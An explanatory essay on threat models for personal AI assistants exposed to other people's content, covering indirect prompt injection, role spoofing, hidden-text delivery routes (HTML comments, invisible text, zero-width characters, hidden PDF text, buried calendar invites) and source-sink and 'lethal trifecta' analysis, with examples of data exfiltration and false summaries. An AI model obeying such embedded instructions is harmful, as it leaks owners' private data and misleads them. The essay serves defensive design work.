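# Threat models for personal AI assistants that read other people's content

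## Personal assistants, threat models and indirect prompt injection

A personal AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for one person. It reads that person's email, checks the calendar, searches the web, drafts replies and, if its settings allow, sends them. Its owner is the one authenticated user on whose behalf it acts. Most of what it reads, though, comes from others, such as emails and invitations from strangers, companies' web pages, and documents shared by colleagues. Imported content is anything the assistant reads that the owner did not write, whether the owner fetched it or it arrived unasked.

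Content from other people can steer the assistant. For example, when an owner asks for a summary of the day's mail, an email written by an attacker can cause the assistant to forward private messages to the attacker. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. To defend against it, a designer needs a threat model, which is a description of what to protect, who might attack it, which entry points they could use, and what the designer is assuming.

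### What an assistant consists of

The core of a personal assistant is a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. It cannot open a mailbox on its own. Its only information, apart from what it absorbed in training, is its context, the text that the surrounding program gives it: the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the owner's request, and whatever the tools have returned so far.

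Tools are functions that the program can run, such as searching the mail, opening a web page or adding an appointment. To use one, the model writes the tool's name and the details in an agreed format, and ordinary software reads this output and runs the tool. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The program adds the owner's request to the context and sends the context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. If the model returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The model may therefore read a dozen outside documents before it answers a one-sentence request.

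The last part is what the tools can reach, which is the owner's accounts and files. The tools work with the owner's permissions. When the assistant sends an email, the mail provider receives a valid request from the owner's account, regardless of which sentence in the context led to it. Assistants vary a good deal in how much they can reach. OpenClaw is an assistant that people run on their own machines. Its *Security trust model* lists what the assistant can do, including running arbitrary commands on the computer, reading and writing files, and messaging anyone if the owner has connected a chat channel.

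Some assistants have more parts than these. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists six components, including memory that persists across sessions and an interface to other agents. Chu also observes that tool results typically go back into the context without any explicit marking of how far to trust them, and this omission causes many of the security problems.

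### What a threat model contains

A threat model begins with the assets, the things worth protecting. For an assistant that handles mail, these include the privacy of the mailbox, the accuracy of the calendar, and the owner's reputation with people who receive messages from the account.

Chu describes an adversary by position (outside the system, a user with limited access, or a supplier of its components), knowledge of how the system works, goal, and persistence. A stranger who sends a malicious email to get somebody's bank statements is an outsider who may know little about the assistant, wants to extract private data, and tries once. A stranger who does this every week for a year is a more persistent adversary, and may get past a defence that would stop a single attempt.

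Entry points are the routes by which an adversary's input reaches a system. For personal assistants, they are mostly places where people can leave text, such as an inbox, a comment field or a shared folder. A trust boundary separates two sides that deserve different amounts of trust, so software has to check whatever crosses it. OpenClaw's developers draw one around each installation, with a single operator, or a team whose members trust each other, inside it. They do not support mutually hostile users sharing an installation.

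Readers tend to skip a threat model's assumptions, but the value of the rest depends on them. Choi and colleagues assume that the assistant, its tools and the outside services are all honest and correctly built. The attacker knows the data format that the assistant uses and can write content that the assistant will later retrieve, such as an email or a product review, but cannot alter the developer's instructions or the user's request. The security goal is that the assistant's actions stay consistent with the user's intentions whatever the outside content contains. This threat model is complete, though small. Because it assumes that tools are honest, it does not cover dishonest toolmakers, and anyone who installs tools from unknown makers needs a different threat model.

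### Who is asking, what they may do, and who wrote this

Authentication, authorization and authorship all concern trust, and they are easy to confuse when discussing assistants. Authentication establishes who is asking, for instance by a password or a paired phone. Authorization determines what that person may do. Authorship refers to who wrote a particular piece of text.

Engineers have long separated authentication from authorization. OpenClaw's developers, for example, warn that the key used to route a message to the right conversation doesn't give anyone permission to do anything. They advise people to decide first who can talk to the assistant, then where it can act, and only then to consider the model, assuming that someone can manipulate it.

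Checking the owner's identity and permissions doesn't establish who wrote the content the assistant reads, which is a less familiar question. Suppose the owner logs in and asks for a summary of unread mail. The login is genuine and the owner has the right to read this mailbox and send from it, but a stranger wrote the third email. When the program copies that email into the context, the stranger's words appear alongside the owner's request and could affect how the assistant uses the owner's tools. OpenClaw warns its users that even if only the owner can message the assistant, web pages, emails, attachments and pasted text can all carry hostile instructions.

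A login verifies who sent a message, but the sender may not have written all of it. If the owner pastes a paragraph from a website into the chat, for example, a stranger's words arrive in an authenticated message from the owner.

Developers try to rank the sources of an assistant's input. Chu gives the usual order as developer, operator (the business or person who deploys the assistant), user and, last, the environment, which covers everything the tools bring in. According to Chu, most implementations in practice treat the environment as if it ranked high. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and considers it the root cause of indirect prompt injection.

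### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the person talking to the model writes the attacking text. Typically, a user of a public chatbot tries to override the developer's rules or extract the hidden instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places text in imported content to make the assistant do something its owner did not ask for. The attacker never talks to the assistant and need not have an account. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, treats direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection as separate classes. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for the indirect case, in which a third party misleads the model by planting instructions in the conversation. OpenAI compares this to phishing,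 with the AI in place of the person who receives the email.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced and named indirect prompt injection in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user. Companies had just begun to connect language models to search engines and office software, and Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model that retrieves outside text can receive instructions from whoever wrote it. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code, and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4.

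The paper's list of delivery routes is still useful. An attacker can leave text where a search will find it, email it directly, trick users into pasting it themselves, or hide it, for instance by planting a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The paper reports that text invisible to a human reader also worked in Bing Chat's browser sidebar, which could read the page the user had open. In early 2023, when few people had a personal assistant that could read mail, look up private data and send messages accordingly, the paper described attacks on such assistants as something that "could be possible".

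### Why it works

The model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, including the developer's instructions, the owner's request and a stranger's email. It has to work out from that sequence who wrote each part.

In a narrow sense, the stream does contain marks that no outsider can forge. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, explain that programs separate the messages with reserved special tokens and follow each opening token with a label for the sender's role, such as "user" or "tool". An outsider cannot type a special token, because the software converts any characters in an email that look like one into several ordinary tokens. The model could therefore identify the sender's role with perfect reliability by going back to the most recent special token and reading the label after it.

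Present models do not reliably follow that rule, so an imperfect forgery can be good enough. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the reason inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell the labels apart from a model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the trace that a label leaves. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as "reasoning" when correctly labelled, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as a user's message. Text in the style of a role left the same internal trace as text labelled with that role, and when style and label conflicted, the trace matched the style. Ye and colleagues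 conclude that a command in a web page takes effect because it sounds like something a user would write.

Edelman and colleagues find a more mixed picture. They gave models a conversation, picked out a few words, and asked whether the message with those words was a tool result. In some trials the style of the text pointed to the wrong sender. In others the text was random and only counterfeit separators pointed the wrong way. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash hardly ever erred over style but failed on the counterfeit separators, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 erred more often over style. An attacker can of course use both at once, and in simulated office tasks that combination made most of the tested models carry out the planted request more than 95% of the time. (The planted requests were ordinary errands of the kind a user might set, so this figure measures successful impersonation and not willingness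 to do harm.)

Training against one kind of forgery did little against the other. After being trained to resist misleading style, the open model Qwen3.5-27B did very well on new examples of it but remained largely vulnerable to false separators. Training against false separators gave no protection against misleading style. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to discount one unreliable cue but kept relying on the other.

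### The comparison with SQL injection

Web developers often notice that indirect prompt injection resembles SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a careless program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command with blanks in it and supplying the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value, whatever it contains.

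In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, warns against equating the two attacks. He grants that both can turn data into instructions, as when a job candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve it. But a database handles commands and values by different means, so an engineer can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. In his view, detecting attacks, training models to favour the real instructions and marking imported text as data all try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has, and he wants engineers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders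 can trick into misusing its authority. He advises them to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Programs often "escape" outside text, for example by putting a backslash before each quotation mark so that the receiving software does not take it for the end of a field. Conventional software then treats the escaped mark as ordinary text, but Choi and colleagues note that language models often read it as a real boundary, because they interpret structure by likelihood and not by strict rule.

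The special tokens arguably undercut David C's argument, since the separation does exist in the stream and models have merely failed to learn it. Edelman and colleagues allow that better training data may entirely solve the role spoofing they describe. That would help, but an assistant would still lack the protection that a parameterised query gives a database, because an assistant has to let imported text influence what it does. One task in their tests asks the assistant to read the latest email and, if it names a time and place, add the meeting to the calendar. The sender's words properly decide whether an appointment appears in the calendar, and where. A model that knew the author of every word would still have to judge how much influence each author should have over each action.

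With most software, the person to worry about is the one who logs in. With a personal assistant, that person is the owner, whom the designer usually has good reason to trust. An attacker may never log in and only has to write something the assistant will read. How should the assistant's design and threat model account for a trusted user and untrusted content?

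## What trusting the one authenticated user does and does not settle

Designers of personal assistants often summarize their main assumption as "trust the authenticated user completely." This combines four claims, and each can be true while another is false.

1. The session claim: the session belongs to the owner, so whoever is giving the orders is the person the assistant works for.
2. The permission claim: the owner may do anything with their own data.
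3. The goodwill claim: the owner means themselves no harm.
4. The authorship claim: everything the assistant reads during the session expresses the owner's will.

Hardly anyone would state the authorship claim in that form, but designers assume it when they decide that a session is trustworthy and then treat all the text in it the same way.

Suppose an owner logs in to her laptop and asks her assistant to summarize the morning's mail. Text in a stranger's message leads the assistant to forward her latest bank statement to an outside address. The session claim holds because she was the person logged in, the permission claim holds because she has every right to send her own statement to anyone, and the goodwill claim holds because she meant herself no harm. Only the authorship claim is false, because she asked only for a summary and the stranger chose the forwarding. A stronger password or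 a stricter check on what she may send would not have helped.

If an assistant can edit its own configuration, a stranger's text might get it to accept orders from new people, and then the session claim fails too. OpenClaw's developers restricted such edits in version 2026.4.23. They replaced a list of forbidden changes with a short list of the only changes permitted, according to an advisory in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. They rated the problem as high severity even though only the owner could reach the entry point, because their security model treats the language model as "not a trusted principal".

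### The work that trust in the owner saves

A bank's customer-service chatbot talks to thousands of people, so its designers have to stop customers from reading each other's records. If the session claim holds for a personal assistant, its designers can skip that work, as OpenClaw's developers do. Anyone who authenticates to an OpenClaw installation as an operator can list and read the conversations stored there. The developers describe the roles they offer to teams as guardrails for collaboration and don't promise isolation.

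The permission claim removes the need to hide settings from the owner of a personal assistant, who can open the settings file anyway. A company with a public chatbot may want to keep its standing instructions confidential, in which case a user who extracts them has carried out an attack. Requests to reveal a personal assistant's settings are still suspicious when they appear in text written by a stranger. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* lists demands to reveal hidden instructions or paste log files among the signs of untrustworthy text.

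If the goodwill claim holds, the assistant doesn't have to defend itself against its owner's requests. If she asks it to delete one of her folders, refusing protects nobody. She can still make mistakes, so a designer may want the assistant to ask for confirmation before large deletions. This safeguard can be much simpler than one against an attacker, because an owner who makes a mistake isn't trying to get around it.

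Trusting the one authenticated user simplifies the threat model, but it settles less about permission than it seems to, because "their own data" is seldom only theirs. In the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Cute faces like Muse Charm are a Trojan horse* (2026), a lawyer who represents survivors of stalking and sexual exploitation discusses Meta's keychain-sized assistant, which encourages people to connect their email, messages, photographs and financial accounts. She points out that private communications involve several people. A friend who confided in the owner by email agreed to tell only the owner. Similarly, an employee may be allowed to read a contract in their work email but have no right to publish it. A threat model should therefore count other people's confidences among the assets to protect, even when the owner is fully trusted.

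Trusting the owner also doesn't protect the owner, who could be held responsible for an action that a stranger chose. In November 2026, three Singapore government agencies warned in a joint advisory on personal AI agents that attackers may hide harmful instructions in websites, emails and messages. According to UA.News' *Singapore authorities warn of risks of personal AI agents*, the agencies added that users may be liable for what agents do on their behalf, depending on the circumstances and the law.

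### When someone else is in the session

The session claim fails when another person obtains the owner's credentials. Assistants hold many of these, because they need a key or token for every account they use. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw threat model MAESTRO framework analysis* reported that OpenClaw kept access tokens and pairing credentials in unencrypted files, so anyone who could read the owner's disk could use them to take over the connected accounts. The conversation logs are on the same disk, and OpenClaw's developers tell users to "treat disk access as the trust boundary". They also count anyone who can change the configuration as a trusted operator, which includes a thief who gains that access.

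Shared devices and shared passwords cause a milder version of the same problem. If a couple use one password for one installation, the assistant cannot tell them apart. According to the release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2*, everyone who holds a shared token or password has a single owner identity, with one set of preferences and one GitHub connection. The developers recommend personal sign-in for people who need separate profiles.

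The owner may also deliberately let other people message the assistant, such as a housemate who wants to ask about the shopping list. The housemate can then steer every tool the assistant has in that conversation, because OpenClaw does not work out separate permissions for each sender. Keeping separate memories for the owner and the housemate helps their privacy, but it doesn't reduce what either of them can make the assistant do. Wirken, another open-source gateway between messaging apps and AI agents, has a related weakness. According to Help Net Security's *Wirken* (2026), when one person in a shared channel approves an action of a certain grade, the approval covers every sender until it expires.

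OpenClaw has been moving towards more shared use. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the August release added shared cloud sessions. Since version 2026.9.2, an agent with the relevant tools can also read and search other agents' conversations in the same installation, including other users' transcripts, unless someone narrows the default setting. This is convenient for one person with several agents, but in a household the session claim needs checking again after an upgrade.

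All these failures have familiar remedies, such as disk encryption, personal logins, a short list of permitted senders, and a separate installation for anyone the owner doesn't trust. None of these remedies protects against an email from a stranger that the rightful owner asks the assistant to read.

### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw's developers have described the single-owner assumption in unusual detail. They draw one trust boundary around each gateway, the program that connects the chat channels to the model and decides which tools may run. The boundary also includes any devices the owner pairs with the gateway, such as a Mac, on which the gateway can then run commands. People who distrust each other therefore need separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

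Inside the boundary, the assistant may by default run any command on the gateway's machine or on a paired device without asking first. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* still listed this as the default in November 2026. A sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine, is optional. Under the trust model, the absence of approval prompts is an intentional choice for a trusted single operator and not a vulnerability by itself.

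The developers describe their approach as "identity first, scope next, model last". At the identity stage, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and the message doesn't reach the model unless the owner approves the sender. Scope covers the assistant's tools and where it can act. The developers put the model last to limit the damage when someone manipulates it. They base this order on experience, writing that most failures happen because somebody messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked.

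This design is justified partly by its simplicity. With one boundary around the whole installation, the owner only has to decide whether each person is inside or outside. A finer scheme would need a correct permission check in every tool, and an assistant that can run arbitrary commands could get around many of those checks. Operating systems already separate accounts and machines, so it makes sense to rely on them when users need protection from each other.

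OpenClaw also wants to preserve the owner's freedom. Its statement of the project's aims describes its security as "a deliberate tradeoff", meant to keep the assistant powerful while leaving risky choices to the operator. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* gives the aim of protecting people "without taking away operator choice". A person who runs the assistant on her own computer could type the same commands herself, so if every command really came from her, an approval prompt would only make her confirm her own request.

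Once the assistant reads imported content, a command may not come from the authenticated user, and much of the advice in OpenClaw's documentation follows from this. The developers tell owners to treat links, attachments and pasted instructions as hostile by default. OpenClaw's *Security and access control* recommends giving the assistant its own email account and phone number in most set-ups, and advises against full autonomy over personal messages. This advice is good, but it fits poorly with a default that lets the assistant run any command without asking for approval.

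In *Safer Than YOLO*, the developers call the no-prompt mode "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use" and introduce an optional mode in which a second model reviews commands that match no existing rule, but they add that they are "not changing the default today". OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends the reviewed mode for coding agents under the heading "Recommended default", even though it is not the actual default. Convenience has influenced other defaults too. An earlier version of OpenClaw's set-up routine gave new local installations a set of messaging tools, and a later fix restored file and command tools.

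The order of the stages causes a deeper problem. The identity check can stop a stranger who messages the assistant directly. But when he emails the owner and she asks for a summary, the check applies only to her. It correctly lets her request through, and the stranger's text comes with it. The remaining defenses are scope, which is wide by default, and the model, which the developers tell everyone not to rely on. If the owner is the assistant's only user and lets it read her mail, scope has to provide nearly all the protection.

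OpenClaw's developers could fairly reply that they have hidden none of this. They write that there is no "perfectly secure" setup, they advise owners to start with the smallest access that works, and they supply the settings for doing so. Their network defaults are cautious as well: on an ordinary installation, only programs on the same machine can reach the gateway. An owner who follows the advice closely gets a much safer assistant than the trust model alone would suggest. Many owners won't, however, and the defaults decide for them. (The developers usually close reports that show an injection and no bypass of another control, which is consistent with the model.)

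Wirken's developers started from the opposite assumption, that any agent can be turned against its owner. According to Help Net Security, neither the agent nor the model handles the owner's credentials, and commands run in a temporary container without network access. If the container is unavailable, the software refuses to run commands, although the owner can switch this protection off. Reading needs no approval, but an action that changes something does, at least the first time. This account describes the design and doesn't report results from attacks on it, and some outbound traffic still escapes the controls. The design does show that developers can trust the owner without trusting commands issued in the owner's name.

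### Pasted text and forwarded files

An obvious fix is to trust whatever the owner types and distrust everything else. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly this position in studying defences that sit outside the model and decide which actions to allow. In its threat model, the developer's instructions and the user's direct input are trusted, while web pages, emails, files, tool results, saved memory and the output of other agents are not.

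The most careful defences against prompt injection rely on provenance labels, which are records, kept outside the model, of who wrote each piece of data and what it was derived from. Designers usually simplify the first labelling step by marking everything in the user's message as trusted. If someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text, that text is labelled as trusted, and every later check enforces the wrong label. Narisetty and colleagues credit this point to Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022. They add a related risk in FIDES, a deployed system that treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it. They found that none of the systems they surveyed adequately specified how labels are assigned.

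Willison's example involves a trick, but people also put text they didn't write into their messages during ordinary use. They paste in error logs to ask what went wrong, or a job advertisement to get help with an application. A web chat window can detect a paste and could label the pasted text separately. An assistant that receives instructions through a messaging app gets a single string, with no record of which words its owner typed.

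Attached files are easier to handle, since the program can detect that it has received a file. When OpenClaw extracts the text of an attached document, it puts markers around the text and records the source as external, even though the owner supplied the file. This is the right way to treat a forwarded file, but it is harder to apply everywhere. Security Boulevard's *Compromise OpenClaw with prompt injections in message objects* (2026) reported that images and shared locations reached the model without the markers that OpenClaw puts around web pages. An attacker could, for example, write a message at the bottom of a picture in a colour so close to the background that the owner who forwards the picture sees nothing odd.

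Forwarded messages have a similar effect. *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the example of a "Good morning" greeting forwarded on WhatsApp or Signal with an attack inside it. The sender really is the user's friend and means well. An OpenClaw user asked in a community support thread, *Prompt Injection via Telegram pipeline*, how to handle hostile text that seemed to be arriving through email forwarded to Telegram. The answer warned that attachments, pasted logs and forwarded messages can all carry injections, "even from a trusted sender".

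A list of permitted senders doesn't stop other people's text from reaching the model. OpenClaw controls who may trigger the assistant separately from which surrounding text the model sees. By default, the model receives quoted replies, earlier messages in a thread and forwarded material unfiltered, including text from people who are not on the list. If a permitted friend replies to a stranger's message in a group and asks the assistant about it, the stranger's message can enter the context too. Owners can filter this material by sender, but the assistant then misses parts of the conversation.

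What the owner wants done with the pasted text also matters. If she asks for a summary, the text is only material to summarize. If she pastes installation steps from a website and asks the assistant to carry them out, she has adopted them to some extent, and an assistant that ignored them all couldn't do what she asked. But she probably hasn't read every step, so it seems reasonable to read her request as covering only what the installation needs. That may include downloading a file and changing a setting, but not emailing her address book to anyone. A step that calls for this still has only its author's authority.

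It will often be hard to decide when outside text should drive an action. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks where it legitimately must do so the deepest open problem in the area. Existing defences mostly ask the user to approve the action, but attackers can deceive the user, and repeated prompts are tiring.

### Macro viruses and marked downloads

Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with older attacks in which software treats data as commands, such as SQL injection and the planting of hostile code in web pages. The macro viruses of the 1990s belong in the same group and are the closest precedent for attacks on an assistant with a trusted owner.

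A macro is a small program stored inside an office document. Microsoft built macros into Word and Excel so people could automate repetitive work, and some macros ran as soon as a user opened the file. In 1995 a virus called Concept used this to copy itself into Word's default template, and from there into other documents the user saved. In 1999 the Melissa virus used the victim's email program to send an infected document to the first 50 entries in the address book, so the recipients saw a message from someone they knew.

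The right person had logged in, she was entitled to open documents and send email, and she had no wish to harm herself, so the operating system had no basis for blocking the macro. The macro ran with her permissions because the software treated her decision to open a document as a decision to run any code its author had put inside. As with the forwarded bank statement, the session, permission and goodwill claims were true, but the authorship claim was false because she had not written the instructions.

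Microsoft first relied on warnings. Word 97 could tell users that a document contained macros and ask whether to enable them, but users seldom had any way to judge, and attackers learned to write documents that urged people to click "enable". Microsoft began a sturdier approach in 2004 with Windows XP Service Pack 2, which marked files that arrived from the internet. From 2010, Office opened marked documents in a restricted, read-only view. In 2022, 27 years after the Concept virus, Microsoft made Office block macros in marked files by default and removed the one-click button for enabling them.

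The mark was useful for two reasons. Windows stored it alongside the file, outside the document's text, so whoever wrote the document could not remove it by changing what the text said. Ordinary code in Office also enforced the rule without having to decide whether a particular macro was malicious. OpenClaw's markers around external text resemble the Windows mark, but on their own they lack this enforcement by code. OpenClaw writes them into the context and relies on the model to give the text inside them less weight.

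The mark could disappear when a user copied a file to a drive with a different format or extracted it from certain archives and disk images, so attackers began to pack their documents in those archives and images. Text loses its origin in much the same way when a user pastes it. This did little harm in Office, because a paragraph copied from a downloaded document into a new one brings no macro with it, but the words of that paragraph can be enough to attack an assistant.

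The problem was also easier for Office, which could switch off a document's macros and still show its text. An assistant has no comparable switch, because the words it must read to summarise an email may also steer it. A designer can instead switch off the assistant's tools. OpenClaw's developers suggest a version of this, in which a separate "reader" agent with no tools, or only read-only ones, passes a summary to the main assistant. The summary still derives from the stranger's email, so the main assistant should treat it as imported content too.

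## Mapping imported content to the actions it can trigger

To assess how much harm imported content could do, a designer has to trace it from the channel where it enters the assistant to every action it might influence. Security engineers use the term "source" for a channel through which an attacker's text can reach the assistant, and "sink" for an action or output, such as sending an email, that does harm when an attacker steers it.

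This section illustrates the procedure with an invented assistant that works for one owner and reads four kinds of imported content: email, calendar invitations, downloaded documents and web pages. It can take five actions that would interest an attacker: send an email, fetch a web address, change a file, write to its own memory and answer its owner.

### Listing the sources

For each source, the designer records who can write to it, whether the assistant reads it on request or automatically, what the software extracts that the owner cannot see, and where the text goes next. The example assistant's list looks like this.

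| Source | Who can write to it | When the assistant reads it | What the owner may not see | Where the text goes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | On request, and every morning for a summary | Comments in the message's code, invisible text, zero-width characters | Summaries, draft replies, memory |
| Invitations | Anyone, or only known senders, depending on the calendar's settings | When the owner asks about her schedule | Titles of events that the calendar has folded away | The answer, later turns of the same conversation |
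| Downloaded documents | The author and anyone who has edited the file | On request | Text stored in the file but absent from the printed page | Summaries, other files, memory |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post a comment or review | On request, and while following links during a search | Hidden parts of the page | The answer, the next address to fetch |

More people can usually write to a source than its owner expects. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) explain that Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. They expect most people to keep the default, partly because Google warns that the "known senders" setting may reveal to someone that they are not in the user's contacts. A stricter setting also doesn't protect the user from a spouse, a boss or a former friend.

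"On request" can also be misleading, because the owner doesn't necessarily choose what the assistant reads. If she asks about a project, the assistant may search her whole mailbox and find a stranger's email that she has never opened. The last column matters because text can persist after the task that brought it in. For instance, if the assistant saves a note about a document, its memory becomes a source in later sessions.

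### Text the owner cannot see

A PDF may contain machine-readable text, used for search and reading aloud, that differs from what appears on the page. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, used this difference to test two AI assistants, Claude and Codex. He prepared two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second version also had hidden text, which included a sixth problem, an instruction for any AI solver to identify its provider and version, and a request involving a cryptographic signature. He gave each assistant each version in a fresh session, with the same neutral request for a complete worked answer sheet.

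Both assistants solved only the problems on the page when given the ordinary version, but with the altered version they also solved the sixth problem correctly. Neither complied with the signing request or visibly answered the question about its identity. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page and that it had included it for completeness. Codex solved the hidden problem even though it wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content and not as instructions.

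Howard ran each combination once, so the experiment cannot show how often this happens. Claude's answer is also defensible, since it told the reader about the discrepancy. Still, both assistants ignored hidden text that looked like an order to a machine and acted on hidden text that looked like part of the assignment. A filter that searches for commands would have missed the sixth problem. That problem was harmless in a quiz, but an extra item hidden in a supplier's order form might get through in the same way.

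*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reports on a phishing campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. The sample email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge senders by reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader, with the password in the message. In case the reader overlooked the email, it also carried hidden instructions that could make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent.

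Barracuda listed four common ways to hide such instructions: comments in the message's HTML code, styling that makes text invisible, characters with no width, and Base64, an encoding that turns text into apparently random letters. It did not say how widespread the campaign was. Hidden text in general is certainly common in phishing. According to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails padded with hidden, harmless text. The senders were trying to get past security filters, though, so the number is weak evidence about attacks on assistants.

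Sometimes an attacker can hide content from the user without a technical trick. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* reports that Google Calendar's interface displayed only the five most recent events, so an attacker could send several invitations and leave the hostile one under "Show more", where Google's assistant Gemini still read it.

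A designer can fill in this column most reliably by capturing the exact text the program passes to the model and comparing it with what appears on the owner's screen. The file format's documentation is a poor substitute because different programs extract different things from the same file.

### Content and installed components

Skills and tool servers belong on a separate list. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an owner installs so the assistant can do a new kind of task. A tool server is a program that gives the assistant extra tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to tools.

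Skills and tool servers have more authority than an email, which can do harm only by influencing the model. An owner installs a skill so that the assistant will follow its instructions. A tool server runs its own code and receives every request the assistant sends to it, so a malicious one could copy those requests without misleading the model. As with other software, the defence is to decide whom to trust before installing anything.

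Even a trustworthy tool server brings in content written by outsiders. A GitHub server, for example, passes on bug reports that anyone can write. The designer should put the server's code on the list of components and the bug reports on the list of sources.

If an assistant can install components by itself, a stranger might persuade it by email to install a malicious one. Installation is then one of its most dangerous sinks. The example assistant cannot do this, and its owner installs every component by hand.

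### Listing the sinks

Most sinks are tools that send something out or change something, but some tools that appear only to read are sinks too. Fetching a web page can send data out because the address can carry information. An attacker who controls a website can have the assistant request a page whose address ends with the owner's account number, and then read the number in the server's log. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that any tool able to make a web request can leak data this way, even if it only loads an image. A link that the owner clicks can also leak data this way.

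Next to each sink, the designer should note the details an attacker would want to choose. For an email, these are the recipient, wording and attachments. For a file, they are the name and new contents.

Designers easily forget the assistant's answer to its owner, since it involves no tool call. One of Barracuda's examples is an invoice email with a hidden block that tells a summarizing AI to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The assistant only has to write a summary. An employee who believes it then sends money to the attacker, using her own authority and bank login. The summary may fool her more easily than the email itself would. Nassi and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to give confidential information to a website if a trusted assistant shows them the link.

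### Joining the two lists

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how the company uses source-sink analysis, a method from conventional security engineering. An attacker needs both a source, such as a hostile email the assistant reads, and a sink, such as a tool for sending email. The email does no harm if the assistant can do nothing harmful with it, and the tool is safe while only the owner influences it. In the attacks OpenAI most often sees developed against ChatGPT, the attacker tries to convince it to send secret information from a conversation to a third party.

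OpenAI gives an example that outside researchers reported in 2025. An email about a company restructuring listed plausible office tasks, then claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authority to submit an employee's name and address to an outside web page for checking. The email was the source, and the request to the web page was the sink. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a new employee process. That request is unusually broad and matches the subject of the attack, so the 50% figure isn't an estimate of the success rate in everyday use.

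OpenAI reports that filters that classify incoming text as hostile or ordinary don't usually catch attacks this well developed. To recognize this email, a filter would have to detect that the claim of authority was false. Schneier (2025) argues in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* that there are infinitely many prompt injections and no way to block them as a class. But a particular assistant has few enough sources and sinks to list. The example assistant has four sources and five sinks, so there are 20 pairs to examine.

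For each pair of source and sink, the designer should establish whether text from the source can be in the context while the sink is available, what private data the assistant could access at that time, and whether the owner's ordinary tasks ever require the source to affect the sink. The pairs differ most on the last point. A web page has to influence which address the assistant fetches next, or the assistant couldn't follow links. Ordinary tasks seldom require a downloaded document to determine who receives an email, so the designer can often remove that pair altogether.

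### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Examining all twenty pairs takes a while, and an owner who connects a new tool in their spare time won't do it. Two short tests can identify the worst pairs.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. If an assistant has all three, an attacker can use the untrusted content to make it collect private data and send it out. The trifecta accounts for private data, which source-sink pairs leave out. It also helps people who combine tools from different makers, because tools that are reasonable individually may together supply all three parts. Sometimes a single tool supplies all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues, read private code and create pull requests.

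The trifecta is a test for data theft and doesn't cover other kinds of harm. An assistant with no way to communicate outside could still follow instructions on a web page to delete the owner's files, or could give her a false phone number for her bank. An owner who checks only for tools that send messages will also miss that data can leave through an image her browser loads when it displays an answer.

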